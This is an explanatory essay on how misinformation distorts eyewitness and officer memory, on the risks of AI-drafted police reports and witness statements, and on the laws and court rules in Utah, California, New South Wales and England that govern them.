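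Szpitalak and Polczyk (2021), in *Mediators and Moderators of Reinforced Self-Affirmation*, review further evidence that people sometimes report a false detail while remembering the true one. In one experiment, researchers explained the deception after the test, and many people who had given the false answer could then correctly say what had been in the film and what had been in the later text. In another, some people gave the false answer even though they could consult both sources while answering, apparently because they trusted the researcher's text more than the original.

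Szpitalak and Polczyk tried to raise people's trust in their own memories. Participants wrote down their greatest achievements and received praise for their memory. In three experiments this made them less likely to adopt false details, and the effect depended on their confidence in their memory, not on their general self-confidence. The method would be risky for police because praise from an officer may make a witness surer of everything she says, including her mistakes. A jury could then rely less on her confidence to judge her accuracy.

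Most of the warnings in these experiments are also unsuitable for real cases, because the researchers knew that the account was wrong and said so. An officer usually knows only that the witness may have talked to others or read the news. Warnings that mentioned only the possibility of errors, however, were not detectably weaker than more specific ones. The most effective warnings, used in three studies, explained the experiment's purpose and design to participants before the test, and no reliable misinformation effect remained. Police cannot do quite the same, but they can explain how conversations and news reports get into people's memories. In *Sensitization instructions can reduce the misinformation effect*, Spearing, Mah and colleagues developed instructions that an interviewer could use without knowing what a witness had read. These can reduce the effect and make a witness's confidence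 a better guide to her accuracy.

A warning may help less in a police station than in experiments. After a warning, people still reported more false details on recall tests than on recognition tests, and an interview is closer to a recall test. Blank and Launay think this difference may be due to chance, because it was one of 14 they looked for. Timing may also matter. In two recent experiments on people who had taken an early test, a warning helped when given soon after the false account, but not when given a day later.

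### Checking an AI-written report

Ferguson (2025) points out in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports* that police reports are often the only official record of an incident, and that they influence whether a suspect stays in jail before trial and whether he pleads guilty. Software can now draft these reports. According to FAS's *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*, some systems have the officer type in the facts or answer spoken questions, while the most ambitious need only the recording from a body-worn camera. An officer using a system of this last kind may read the software's account of an incident before putting his own into words.

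The officer then has to review the draft, which works well for catching absurd errors. SmarterArticles' *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (2026) describes a draft from Heber City, Utah, in which an officer turned into a frog, because his camera had picked up *The Princess and the Frog* from a television in the room. An error such as writing that a suspect reached into his waistband, when he reached towards it, is much harder to catch and could do far more damage.

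Review by supervisors does not solve the problem. SmarterArticles describes a May 2026 study by the criminologist Ian Adams and colleagues, in which 92 experienced supervisors assessed 80 police reports without knowing how officers had written them. Officers had drafted 20 of the reports with Draft One, an AI product from the body-camera company Axon. The supervisors rated these less accurate, enough to move a typical report from the 50th percentile to the 36th. But they did no better than chance at guessing which reports involved AI, so they could not have picked those out for closer checking.

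Spearing and colleagues tested whether people who read an AI-generated report could be protected by actively checking it for errors or by watching the body-camera footage. The 432 participants read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident and, a day later, an AI-generated report of it that was either accurate or contained false information. They then took memory tests. The false report made their memories less accurate and changed how they saw the incident, especially if they identified strongly with the police.

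Both safeguards reduced the harm but did not eliminate it. The journal article calls them largely effective, and the team's conference summary, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026), says they gave partial protection.

These participants had read about the incident but had not witnessed it. They checked for errors by comparing one text with another, and a false sentence may directly contradict one they remembered. An officer has to compare a sentence with something he saw for a second while thinking about his own safety, so he may find fewer errors. The footage was also the participants' only view of the incident, so it is unclear how much it would add for someone who had been there.

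Body-camera footage is a limited check on a report. A Wyoming police chief quoted by SmarterArticles points out that a camera cannot smell alcohol on a driver's breath. What people already believe about footage can also affect what they see in it. In *Believing is Seeing*, Jones, Crozier and Strange (2017) ran two experiments in which people watched body-camera footage, read an officer's misleading report, or did both, and they describe the outcome as biased viewing. An officer who reads a false draft before checking it against the recording may see what the draft led him to expect.

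### First accounts and leading questions

Long-standing rules for handling witnesses fit the evidence fairly well. The US Justice Department's 1999 guide for police on eyewitness evidence tells officers to separate witnesses, ask them not to discuss the incident with each other and encourage them to avoid media accounts. These steps address what went wrong after the murder of Anna Lindh, when witnesses waited together in one room. But the guide is not binding, and it depends on officers arriving before the witnesses have talked.

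Guidance on interviews follows the same principle. In England and Wales, the official guidance *Achieving Best Evidence* recommends that interviewers first ask for an uninterrupted account, then use open questions, and ask leading questions only as a last resort. The barn and baby-carriage experiments show why leading questions should come last. But interviewers often fail to follow such advice, as ChatGPT and the untrained students did when they interviewed children.

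Courts also limit leading questions, but much later. In US federal courts, a lawyer should not normally ask leading questions of a witness he has called, although the opposing lawyer may do so in cross-examination. The rule stops a lawyer from suggesting a new detail to a friendly witness in front of the jury, but it does not remove a detail that she took from a police officer or a chatbot a year earlier. She will give that detail in answer to a neutral question, as part of what she saw.

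The best-supported rule is to record a witness's account before the witness sees anything else, but police do not always apply it to themselves. Many US police departments let officers watch their own camera footage before they write a report. The footage is usually accurate, so it makes the report more accurate, but it is also post-event information. If an officer fired because he thought he saw a gun, a court needs to know what he saw, and a report written after he has watched the recording several times mixes that with what the camera recorded. Some departments require officers to give a first account before they watch. An officer who uses AI to draft reports could similarly dictate what he remembers before he reads the draft.

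### State laws on AI-drafted police reports

Utah passed the first American law on these drafts in 2025. The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires police agencies to have a policy on generative AI. Any report or record that AI wholly or partly created must carry a disclaimer, and its author must certify that it is accurate. The law took effect on May 7, 2025, according to AGORA's *Utah S.B. 180 (Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence)*. A 2026 bill, *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments*, would make agencies publish their AI policies. That would help the public find out what a department allows, but would not change how officers write reports.

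California goes further. Under California's *Penal Code section 13663*, which came from a bill called SB 524, agencies must require the following for any report that software has drafted from camera recordings or from an officer's dictation:

- The report names each AI program used and states prominently that AI wrote it fully or in part.
- The officer signs to confirm that he has reviewed the report and that its facts are true.
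- The agency keeps the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the final report.
- The agency records who used the AI and which recordings it worked from.

The disclosure requirement has the least support from memory research, because the AI label gave readers no detectable protection in the experiment by Sim and colleagues. A defense lawyer can still learn from the label that there is a draft to request, but by then the officer has already read the draft.

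The signature is supposed to catch errors, but an officer who has come to believe a false detail from the draft can sign in good faith. The law does not require him to check the draft against the recording or to look actively for errors, the two safeguards that helped in the experiment by Spearing and colleagues.

Keeping the first draft is more useful because it shows afterwards where a detail came from, though it does not protect the officer's memory. If the draft has the suspect reaching into his waistband and the recording shows him reaching towards it, a court can see that the officer's later testimony may repeat the software's mistake. AGORA's summary of the Utah law does not mention a requirement to keep the first draft. The California law also specifies that a draft is not the officer's statement, presumably so that a lawyer cannot treat the software's errors as the officer's own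 words.

The law treats drafts from dictation and drafts from recordings alike, although the evidence gives a reason to prefer dictation. An officer who dictates puts his own memory into words before he reads the software's draft. If the agency also kept the recording of his dictation, it would have a first account without the software's additions. The law only requires the agency to keep the software's draft and a record of any footage used.

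Lawmakers seem to have been thinking about errors in reports rather than in memory. The bill's author, Senator Jesse Arreguín, said in *Governor Signs Bill Requiring Law Enforcement to Disclose Use of AI* that AI systems invent things at significant rates and that a police report can affect whether someone goes to jail.

Elsewhere in the United States there is often no specific rule. The think tank R Street wrote that California and Utah were so far the only states to regulate AI that works from body cameras. SmarterArticles reports that police in three Wyoming cities were testing AI for reports or evidence in August 2026, though no state law specifically required them to keep the original draft or disclose that AI had helped. In November 2026 prosecutors in Maricopa County, Arizona, warned police about using AI in written narratives. Grigg (2026) obtained an email to police agencies about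 disclosing AI use (*MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives*).

Where disclosure is voluntary, police departments may not disclose that they used AI to write a report. Marketplace's *Police departments are quietly disabling safeguards for AI-generated reports* (2025) discusses documents that the journalist Tekendra Parmar uncovered, which show that some agencies had turned off the tools that mark AI-written reports.

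### Witness statements written with AI

The police laws above concern what officers write. A witness to an accident may sign a statement that software drafted from her interview, as in the Hertfordshire trial. California's definition covers systems that draft police report narratives, so it does not clearly apply to such a statement.

The Supreme Court of New South Wales in Australia requires more than disclosure. Its practice note on generative AI, which took effect in February 2025, bans using AI to generate the content of affidavits or witness statements, or to alter, strengthen, dilute or rephrase a witness's evidence. Each statement must also declare that AI did not generate its content. The court reasons that a statement should contain the person's own knowledge.

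This rule fits the evidence better than a label does, because it applies before the witness reads an altered version of her own words. The choice-blindness experiments suggest she might accept such a version. A ban on rephrasing also covers changes that introduce no obvious falsehood, such as replacing "hit" with "smashed". However, the court has to rely largely on the declaration, since a finished statement gives few clues to how someone wrote it. The ban also does not help when a witness talked to a chatbot about the accident before she met a lawyer, and then described what she honestly remembered.

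A rule about AI also doesn't stop a lawyer from polishing a statement by hand, which could affect the witness in the same way. The Business and Property Courts in England and Wales have had a broader rule since 2021. Their practice direction on trial witness statements warns that memory is malleable and can change without the person knowing. Statements must be in the witness's own words as far as practicable, and must list the documents she looked at while preparing them. The list cannot undo a document's influence, but it gives the court a partial record of her post-event information. If lawyers treated AI summaries and chatbot conversations as documents for this purpose, the list would also show where an AI-supplied detail could have come from.

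The Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure in England and Wales, set up a working group to consider rules for lawyers' use of AI in preparing court documents, including witness statements. The Council can recommend rules but not make them. Based on the evidence about memory, requiring a witness's own account to be recorded before any person or software shows her another version would protect her more than requiring disclosure of AI use.
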